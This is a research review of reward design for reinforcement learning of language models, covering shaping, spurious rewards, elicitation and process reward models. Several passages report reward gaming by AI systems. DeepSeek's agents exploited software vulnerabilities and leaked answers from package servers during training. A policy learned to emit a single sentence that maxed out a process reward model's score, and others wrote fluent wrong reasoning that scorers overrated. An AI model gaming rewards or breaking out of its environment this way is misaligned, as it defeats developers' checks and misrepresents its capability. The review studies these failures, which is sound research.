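In tasks of finite length, every end state needs a potential of zero, a condition that is easy to miss (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning quality as the potential, and the bonuses for a response add up to the score of the finished text. Because that total differs between responses, the standard theorem alone does not cover this method.

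### What the theorem does not settle

Potential-based bonuses help GRPO much less than their reputation suggests. In the example, every response to the question receives the same total bonus of −0.2, so the group's mean also falls by 0.2 and no advantage changes. If all eight responses are wrong, the policy still learns nothing from them.

Crediting steps separately does not avoid this. The bonuses for A from step 2 onwards add up to +0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, the negative of the potential of the text before step 2. The sum would be the same whatever the policy wrote next, so on average the bonus does not favour any particular continuation. A good potential can make the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

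A designer could instead credit each step only with its own bonus, +0.3 for A's first step and −0.1 for B's. The policy would then learn something from wrong responses, but it could also be rewarded for text that looks promising and doesn't lead to a correct answer, which the theorem was meant to rule out. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards a tool call by how much it improves the correctness of a trial answer. This change in correctness has the form of a potential difference, but GRPO's normalisation violates the theorem's exact conditions. The paper therefore treats the theorem as a "soundness argument" rather than a guarantee.

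The theorem also does not cover the speed of learning. Ng and colleagues reported large savings in learning time on small grid worlds, with potentials based on the distance to the goal, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed why for Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action. Adding the bonuses has the same effect as starting these estimates at the potentials, so a poor potential makes the initial estimates poor. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but a designer rarely knows this value, which in the example is the chance of success from that point on.

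The theorem also does not cover training that stops early, because it compares policies and does not describe how training proceeds. Developers stop when the budget runs out or progress slows, usually far from any optimum, and the policy they have by then can depend heavily on the bonuses. An unprotected bonus may even be the better choice for a short run if it gets the policy to its first successes sooner.

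Researchers disagree about potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* says that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. *Length Value Model* (2026), which builds a potential from predictions of a response's remaining length, recommends a fixed potential because the guarantee does not apply directly to a changing one. Both positions make sense because the guarantee depends on cancellation, where the value that one step adds for a state must equal the value that the next step subtracts. A model that changes only between batches can meet this condition within each response, but the reward will still shift from one batch to the next.

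Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best. Tsao and colleagues assume that each action has a fixed result, and prove that their bonus then preserves the best policies even though it is not a potential difference. Text generation meets this condition, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. But their proof relies on counts of exact states, and long texts rarely recur, so in practice the trained classifier replaces the counts, without the same guarantee.

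All of this concerns bonuses meant to help a policy learn to answer correctly. If a designer wants shorter or more readable responses for their own sake, the added reward, such as a length penalty, must change which policy is best.

### Was this ever the conventional wisdom?

Adding rewards for desired behaviour was common in reinforcement learning generally, but researchers had reservations from early on. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (2002) describes shaping as an artificial addition to the task's own reward that encourages or discourages behaviours. Wiewiora called shaping "powerful but precarious". Ng and colleagues wrote partly to explain well-known bugs that such rewards had caused.

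For language models, the record before 2025 is mixed. Reward models trained on human feedback encoded preferences about behaviour, but they learned them from comparisons rather than from a designer's list. DeepSeek tested scoring individual reasoning steps in *DeepSeekMath*, but according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, the original R1 report lists step scoring as one of two approaches that failed early in the project. In 2024, *Tulu 3*, from the research institute Ai2, used a reward based only on whether the answer was right. R1-Zero later made that approach famous, but researchers had not previously agreed on a different one.

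Checking only the result is now a textbook method for mathematics and code. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview whose later revisions cover R1-Zero, describes training a "thinking" model with a reward that evaluates only the final outcome. Pan and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2025, take the opposing view that a reward should make feedback less sparse, encourage faithful intermediate steps, discourage shortcuts and withstand heavy optimisation. They concede that gains from reward design are hard to interpret, because the algorithm, the data and the sampling method also affect the results.

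### What developers add now

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the default reversed for judging correctness, but not for the reward as a whole. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives a solution to a competitive programming problem a reward of 1 if it earns full credit and 0 otherwise. In the same stage, reward models trained on human preferences score other kinds of responses. The earlier *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reserved human feedback for a separate final stage to improve instruction following and interaction quality.

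*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) similarly uses rules and tests where they are enough, and has the policy itself score responses against a rubric on tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models with different length penalties so that the final model could offer several levels of reasoning effort. The final model learned to imitate more than ten specialists, so the length penalties affected it only indirectly.

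*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) builds the effort level into the reward. The prompt states a number $b$ from 1 to 100, and a response with $\ell$ reasoning tokens loses

$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}$$

where $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length and $C_{\max}$ caps the deduction. The price per token, $k(b)$, falls exponentially as the requested effort rises. GRPO compares responses only with others at the same effort level, so a long response at high effort does not compete with a short one at low effort. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Users can thus choose how much accuracy to give up for a lower cost, which a reward for correctness alone could not teach.

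For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, NVIDIA sought the same saving by using a reward model that had itself been trained with a penalty on reasoning. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) combines verifiable rewards with rubric scores that the model gives its own outputs.

The table sorts the main additions by purpose.

| Recipe | Addition to the correctness check | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reward for using one language | Readability |
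| *DeepSeek-V4* | Length penalty for each reasoning mode | Cost |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rubric scores from the policy acting as judge | Quality where no exact check exists |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Length penalty set by requested effort | Cost |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* | Reward model trained with a reasoning penalty | Cost |
| *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* | Deductions for side effects and break-in attempts | Safe tool use |
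| *Kimi K2* | Rubric scores from self-critique | Quality where no exact check exists |
| Zeng and colleagues | Format reward | Making answers checkable |
| Zeng and colleagues | Length penalties on open-ended tasks | Preventing reward hacking |

The format reward mainly helps the policy earn credit for correct answers, while the other rewards cover things that an answer check does not measure. This supports the second argument for explicit rewards far better than the first. Where correct answers are rare, these developers rely heavily on choosing suitable questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, for example, describes measuring each question's difficulty to decide whether to use the question for fine-tuning or for reinforcement learning.

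A developer's decision to include a component is weak evidence that it works, and few of these additions come with an ablation. DeepSeek did test R1's language reward on a smaller model and found the slight loss in coding described earlier. Zeng and colleagues report ablations that favour their length penalty. The accuracy figures for V4.1-Flash compare effort settings within one model, so they do not show how the model would have performed without the penalty.

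*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* covers five training runs, two of which had no shaping terms. Another run deducted up to 0.25 from responses that were longer than 32,768 tokens and scored no better than their group's average. Unlike a fixed penalty per token, this deduction spares long responses that score above that average. But the runs differ in their tasks as well as their rewards, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any term.

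DeepSeek attributes essentially all of V4.1-Flash's gains from post-training to larger, more varied and more verifiable tasks and environments, and little to reward formulas. It calls its optimisation procedure "unremarkable". It also doesn't rely on the reward alone to control behaviour. During training, its agents exploited software vulnerabilities and found answers leaking from package servers, so DeepSeek restricted what the agents could access and counted a run as failed if the agent crashed its environment.

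## The case that the starting model matters more than the reward

Training with GRPO can raise a model's accuracy even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned each reward by coin toss, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

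The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters that scored 49.4% before training. They trained it five times on the same questions, changing only the rule for giving a reward of 1 instead of 0.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | Its answer matches the key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the starting model | +27.1 |
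| Incorrect | Its answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | It contains a box with something in it | +13.8 |

Of the four substitutes, only the random reward contains no information about the response. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to right, so rewarding them still reinforced mostly sound work. The random reward helped at every nonzero probability they tried, from 0.7 to 0.001. At a probability of 0, all advantages were zero, so training had no effect.

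The fact that most of the rewarded responses happen to be correct does not explain why random rewards work, because most of the penalised ones are correct too. If six of eight responses are correct and four of the eight are rewarded at random, on average three correct responses get an advantage of +1 and three get −1, which cancels out.

The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. Two versions of OLMo2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, improved significantly only with the true reward. Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

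### A habit that training could amplify

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. It had no way to run the code, so it also generated the program's output. The responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for responses in ordinary language. Training with the random reward raised the share with code to 95.6%.

Shao and colleagues then induced the habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code in most responses, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. Nearly all of its improvement during training came from questions on which it stopped using code.

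Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers gave the incorrect reward only to responses without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained as much on MATH-500 as before. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle, although the model almost never used code to solve them.

### Why a random reward might help

Training could amplify a useful habit that the starting model already has, but a random reward does not favour that habit. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how such a reward could still amplify it, and these lead to different predictions.

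| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens common habits | The gain disappears when clipping is off |
| The model memorised the test questions | There is no gain on questions it cannot have seen |
| Strong models tolerate wrong rewards better | Strong models of any family gain, while weak ones do not |
| The test understated the starting accuracy | A better prompt gives a similar gain without training |

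**Clipping.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 and a clipping range of 20%. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase. The lower limit is 0.68, and clipping stops further decreases once the probability falls below it. Random updates therefore raise the token's probability on balance. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, so the effects roughly cancel.

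Shao and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis in 2025 and as a finding in their February 2026 revision. With clipping turned off, random rewards brought no reliable improvement in 650 steps, though some runs improved or worsened by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same main settings and found nearly the opposite over several runs. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

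Chen and colleagues also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This difference in size doesn't rule out the clipping explanation, because the larger part keeps changing direction under random rewards. A small effect that always points the same way could still outweigh it over many steps. The conflicting runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation.

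Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. On LiveMathBench, a test released in May 2025, neither model completed any problem. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

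Wu and colleagues tested whether memorization also explained the gains by generating new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. On these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained with correct rewards. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. These results are not perfectly comparable with those on MATH-500, because the arithmetic reward gave partial credit for numerically close answers and the problems were of a different kind. A habit that helps in competition mathematics may be of little use in long calculations.

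*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorisation inside the network. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the full text of question and answer became less so. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons. But their analysis treated any question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

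Two of their other results suggest that memory is not the only cause. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The MinervaMath test set showed some of the largest changes under spurious rewards, yet Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of the problems when given the first 60% of each one.

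**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage when most responses are correct. With 16 responses of which $n$ are correct, a true reward puts the correct ones above the group's average by a combined

$$\frac{n(16-n)}{16}$$

before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. That is 4 when eight are correct and 3 when twelve are. A random reward loses this amount on average, so a stronger model has less to lose. However, the amount lost is the entire advantage that the true reward would have given, so the average push towards correct answers is zero for every model. The calculation helps to explain why strong models train more steadily under random rewards, but not why they improve.

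Their experiments partly fit the prediction. A Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, in a run without clipping that later collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains. The Llama result counts against the idea that only Qwen models benefit, but it cannot rule out memorization, since Chen and colleagues found signs of contamination in both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1.

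**Evaluation artefacts.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to how a question is presented. In a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that an irrelevant prompt raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default, without any training. Training with the random reward raised it only slightly more. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Oertell and colleagues attributes the gains to evaluation artefacts and algorithm choices, and finds that random rewards do not reliably help.

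This may be the simplest explanation for a large part of the Qwen result. If the default prompt makes a model perform far below its ability, many changes to its parameters could bring the score back up. This explanation does not account for gains on a test where the prompt was already suitable.

### Training on random tokens

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. It measured accuracy on newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

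One experiment compared two checkpoints of the same model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from after a further five billion tokens of a more selective mixture of text. In 16 paired runs, both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When trained on responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on responses written by the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. The number of correct responses rewarded by luck was the same for both learners, so Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain the difference between them.

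The results behind these averages vary widely between runs. In the best run, the later copy went from 13.5% to 80.0% using responses written by the earlier one, but most runs gained far less. Random rewards change the policy differently in each run, and some runs reach a much better policy.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no correct answer and nothing to remember. One group of 32 runs kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other group, the whole prompt was random. Both groups began at 20.5% on real problems. The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while every run without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

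The instruction therefore supplied something that training could use, even though neither the question nor the reward contained any information about correctness. It may have brought out a general way of doing arithmetic. It may also have taught the model to finish its answers properly. The experiment can't separate these effects because it removed the task description and the layout instructions together. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be superficial.

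Their results also complicate the claim that random rewards fail on OLMo. Across twelve copies from the later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points for only three. Random rewards can therefore appear to work or fail depending on which copy of a model a researcher uses. No single explanation covers these experiments. Memorization and a badly chosen prompt probably account for much of the well-known Qwen result, but neither can explain why random rewards helped OLMo in the random-token runs.

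### Does training add abilities or bring out old ones?

The random-reward results suggest elicitation, meaning that training brings out an ability the model already has. But they cannot show that true rewards do only this. To test whether true rewards do more, researchers have given models many attempts at each question before and after training and compared the results.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared starting models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded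 that training makes correct solutions more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

Both can happen if, for example, a test has two questions and training raises the success rate on one but lowers it on the other.

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 61.3% |

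The trained model is much more likely to succeed on a single attempt. But with 256 attempts at the hard question, it finds a solution only 23% of the time, whereas the model before training almost always found one.

Guessing does not seem to explain most of the correct answers, even though many attempts give a model many chances to guess the final number. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results also support this, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

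Some later results support this view. Verma trained Qwen3-14B, and pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. This is weak support, because on a test of 30 questions such a fall would amount to one question. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small OLMo-2 model through 13 stages of training on grade-school problems, and pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these worked no better at the end of training than at the start.

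Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge before training, which fits its ability to solve 94.5% of the problems in 256 attempts at that point. That figure rose to 96.9% after training, so the narrowing in the range of solvable problems that Yue and colleagues observed is not inevitable.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the frequent fall in pass@256 to continued training on questions the model already answers well, which reduces the variety of its answers. The average can therefore fall even when the model gains new abilities. To look for such gains, the researchers selected problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that the model could solve some of these problems during training.

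Failing 256 times does not prove that the starting model could not solve a problem, though. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and would have a 23% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts without any training. A second experiment avoids this difficulty. When the researchers updated the model only on questions it had got wrong eight times out of eight, its overall pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on easier questions could lower it.

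The stage at which reinforcement learning begins also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to unfinished base models. Without prior fine-tuning, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. When the model had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@32. The paper suggests that fine-tuning had already supplied the solutions that the model would otherwise have had to discover. Pass@32 allows only 32 attempts, however, and Yue and colleagues' curves sometimes crossed only after hundreds.

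Evidence from models' internal features is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a positive link by the end. The paper interprets this as evidence that training built new reasoning behaviours. The change shows that the model works differently after training, but a model could use a new feature to reach solutions it could already find by other means.

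In one setting, a reward clearly taught something new. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the full quotation was rewarded, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after 40 steps without progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Partial credit for getting closer to the quotation could teach it to models that had almost no chance of producing it at first. The task is artificial, and this reward effectively spells out the target letter by letter. Still, the result shows that the starting model sets a hard limit only when the reward gives no guidance towards answers the model never samples.

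For ordinary reasoning tasks, the evidence suggests that short runs on small and medium-sized models improve performance mainly by drawing out abilities the base model already has. This fits the habits discussed earlier, such as the reflection that DeepSeek's base model showed before it was trained into R1-Zero. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues in which base models differed in how much they checked and backtracked after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods, and expect that longer training, better exploration and interaction with an environment could go further.

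### What this means for choosing a reward

If accuracy rises by 15 points when a designer tries a new reward on a Qwen model, the reward may not be the cause. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods, one that learns from majority votes and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a 2026 conference recommends testing several model families and including a spurious reward as a control, which shows how much of the gain would have appeared anyway. A later section describes how to divide the gain into parts.

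The same caution applies to negative results. Pradipta's finding that simpler rewards work better came from one small Qwen model, and the extra reward components might have affected a model with different habits differently. For example, OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2 fine-tuned on instructions, wrote code in 98% of its responses and was correct about half as often with code as without. A format reward alone made the model worse. When Shao and colleagues gave that reward only for responses without Python, accuracy rose by 8.9 points. Discouraging code helped this model but would be a bad general rule.

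The choice of reward still matters. The true reward worked best even in the original Qwen experiment, and its lead was clearest on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected. The other rewards changed accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, whose questions may have been in Qwen's training data, the random reward raised accuracy by 10.2 points and the true reward by 15.3.

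The best evidence on how the starting model and the reward interact comes from Mao and colleagues, who trained copies of OLMo-2 taken from different stages of pretraining. For copies from very early in pretraining, the average gain on arithmetic was 0.4 points with true rewards and 0.5 with random ones, so the choice of reward made almost no difference. For copies from the end of pretraining, the gain was 79.5 points with true rewards and 4.3 with random ones. A model has to be good enough to learn from a reward at all, but by the end of pretraining almost all of the gain depended on the rewards being true. Whether the starting model matters more than the reward therefore depends on which models and rewards are compared.

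A bad reward is also less likely to help when the training questions are harder or more varied. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on past AIME problems instead of an easier collection, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that random rewards can help when the questions come from a narrow field where the model is already likely to be right, but degrade its abilities when the questions are varied. Weaker models may also tolerate less error in informative rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, while Qwen2.5-7B still learned with 40% reversed.

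Length of training is the least explored of these conditions. Shao and colleagues' main runs lasted 300 steps, and most of the gains appeared within the first 50. This is what one would expect if training mainly changed how the model presents and approaches problems, in which case further gains would need another source. With the true reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more code, like the models trained on spurious rewards, but later wrote less as its accuracy in ordinary language improved.

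## Whether rewards for intermediate steps add anything

The true and spurious rewards in those experiments each gave a whole response a single score. Whether adding scores for intermediate steps helps depends on where those scores come from and how the update uses them.

### Where step scores come from

People can mark each step of a solution right or wrong. Because this is expensive, developers use such labels to train a process reward model (PRM), a network that predicts the label of a new step.

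Developers can also estimate step labels automatically by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step. The step's score is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that this requires a lot of sampling and can give a wrong step a good score, since a model may still reach the right answer from it. Other developers ask a stronger language model to judge each step, or compare the steps with known facts, such as the calculations in a worked solution.

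Fan and colleagues also trained a judge that reasons about a solution, labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction about the final answer, but the step labels improve too. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a four-billion-parameter judge's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. This method makes step scores easier to obtain, but ProcessBench uses fixed solutions, whereas a policy in training can learn to produce the mistakes that a judge misses.

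### One wrong step

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, gives away 16 pens and sells the rest for $2 each. The correct total is $160, but the policy writes a four-step solution that ends in $180. The table shows how strongly four methods would reinforce or discourage each step.

| Step | Outcome reward | Own label only | Own and later labels | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
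| 12 × 8 = 96 pens | −1 | +0.58 | −2.31 | +0.1 |
| 96 − 16 = 80 pens left | −1 | +0.58 | −2.89 | +0.3 |
| 80 × $2 = $180 | −1 | −1.73 | −3.46 | −0.8 |
| The shop takes $180 | −1 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −0.1 |

The outcome column assumes that half the responses in the group are correct. The next two columns assume that three quarters of all the steps in the group are correct, so a correct step is 0.58 standard deviations above the mean and a wrong one is 1.73 below. The last column assumes that the chance of reaching $160 is 50% at the start, then 60%, 90%, 10% and 0% after successive steps.

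When a response has two correct steps followed by two wrong ones and a wrong answer, an outcome reward penalises all four steps equally. Scoring each step by its own label separates the correct steps from the wrong ones, but it also rewards true statements that don't help solve the problem. *DeepSeekMath* adds the scores of all later steps to each step's own score, which in this example penalises the two correct steps for the mistake that follows them. This tends to even out over many responses, because good early steps usually have better continuations. Still, the same labels can make a step more likely or less likely, depending on how the update uses them.

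Labelling also requires choosing how to judge each step. A labeller who judges each step only by the one before it would mark the last step correct, because it repeats the result of the third.

### From choosing answers to training a policy

The best-known evidence for step labels comes from using them to choose among solutions a model has already written, rather than to train that model. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) trained a verifier on human step labels and used it to score candidate solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% compared with a verifier trained on final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the work as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which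 can be misread to mean that step rewards improved the model that wrote the solutions.

When a scorer only chooses among existing solutions, its mistakes matter only if they favor one of the candidates, but in training the policy learns to produce more of whatever the scorer overrates. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave this as one of three reasons for abandoning process reward models. The other two were that general reasoning is hard to divide into steps, and that checking whether a step is correct is hard to automate and too slow by hand. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking candidate answers, but found that their benefit in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation.

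### Training comparisons

Several studies trained the same policy with and without step rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) checked each step's calculation against a worked solution. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) used medical questions and rewarded reasoning that mentioned the relevant facts. Two others used PRMs for mathematics: PROGRS, described in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), and *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026).

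| Step reward | Policy | Test | Answer only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 53.8% | 63.7% | 49.3% to 61.1% |
| Medical facts | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 3,675 medical questions | 79.5% | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| PROGRS | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 68.4% | – | 74.9% |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Average of six | 24.8% | 10.0% | 27.8% |
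| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of six | 42.0% | 40.9% | 43.6% |

The largest gain, ten points on GSM8K, came from a reward equal to the share of steps that matched the worked solution. But the answer-only run did not use those solutions. Fine-tuning on them might have helped as much, but Palandye and colleagues did not test this. The last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the answer, so the step reward covered much of what an outcome reward checks and added partial credit.

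Training on steps alone made reasoning worse in the paper's measurements on 45 questions, contrary to its abstract. Only 22% of the responses had a valid chain of thought afterward, compared with 56% before training and 40% after training on answers alone. Giving the final answer 10% of the weight and the steps 90% raised the share of valid chains to 60%, while accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 61.1%. Reversing the weights gave lower accuracy than training on answers alone. The researchers suspect that the two signals conflicted, though differences between runs could also explain a dip of this size.

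Kansal and Jha took their facts from a knowledge graph, a database of links such as "this drug may treat that disease". Each question comes with the path of links that leads to its answer, and the reward depends on how many of the path's terms appear in the reasoning. Adding this path reward to an answer-only reward that penalised mistakes heavily raised accuracy by 2.7 points. But adding it to an ordinary reward of 1 or 0 for the answer lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 68.0%. The path reward also did worse than answers alone at all three training sizes when the policy had not first been fine-tuned on medical reasoning. The paper's headline result is that a 14-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger general models, but the paper does not compare this result with an answer-only reinforcement learning run.

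The weights may explain some of this sensitivity. A correct answer received 0.1, a wrong one received −1, and the path reward could add up to 1.5. A wrong answer that mentioned every term therefore scored 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a correct answer that mentioned none. Each group had only two responses, and when two rewards differ, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference. If those two answers formed a group, the wrong one would receive +1 and the correct one −1, so training would reinforce the wrong answer.

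The reward in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) has a similar weakness. Li and Ng wanted to reduce false statements, which they found more often in reasoning models. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8% on a test of telling true answers from false ones, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. A checker compared each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages and scored it +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The total reward was the average of these scores, plus 1 if the answer was correct. A wrong answer whose sentences were all supported therefore earned the same reward as a correct answer whose sentences were all neutral.

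Li and Ng also changed the update. If a response had a negative advantage, they reversed the advantage's sign for supported sentences, and if it had a positive one, they reversed the sign for contradicted sentences. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B went from 48.0% to 83.0% on the same test and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500. Much of that gain could come from ordinary reinforcement learning, since the starting scores are for the model before training. The paper's training curves give a fairer comparison, and they show the full method ahead of both answer-only GRPO and a version that added the factuality scores to the reward without reversing any signs.

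### Fluent wrong reasoning

A PRM's errors can do more damage than errors in a list of facts, because a PRM may reward reasoning that only looks sound. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. With a PRM from Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never rose above 4%. With one from Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. Under Qwen's PRM, a response's score was the score of its worst step, so the policy could avoid a low score by writing no mathematics.

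To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) depended on the wording. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because elaborate but wrong mathematics would keep its score when rephrased, and the policy still solved almost none of the problems.

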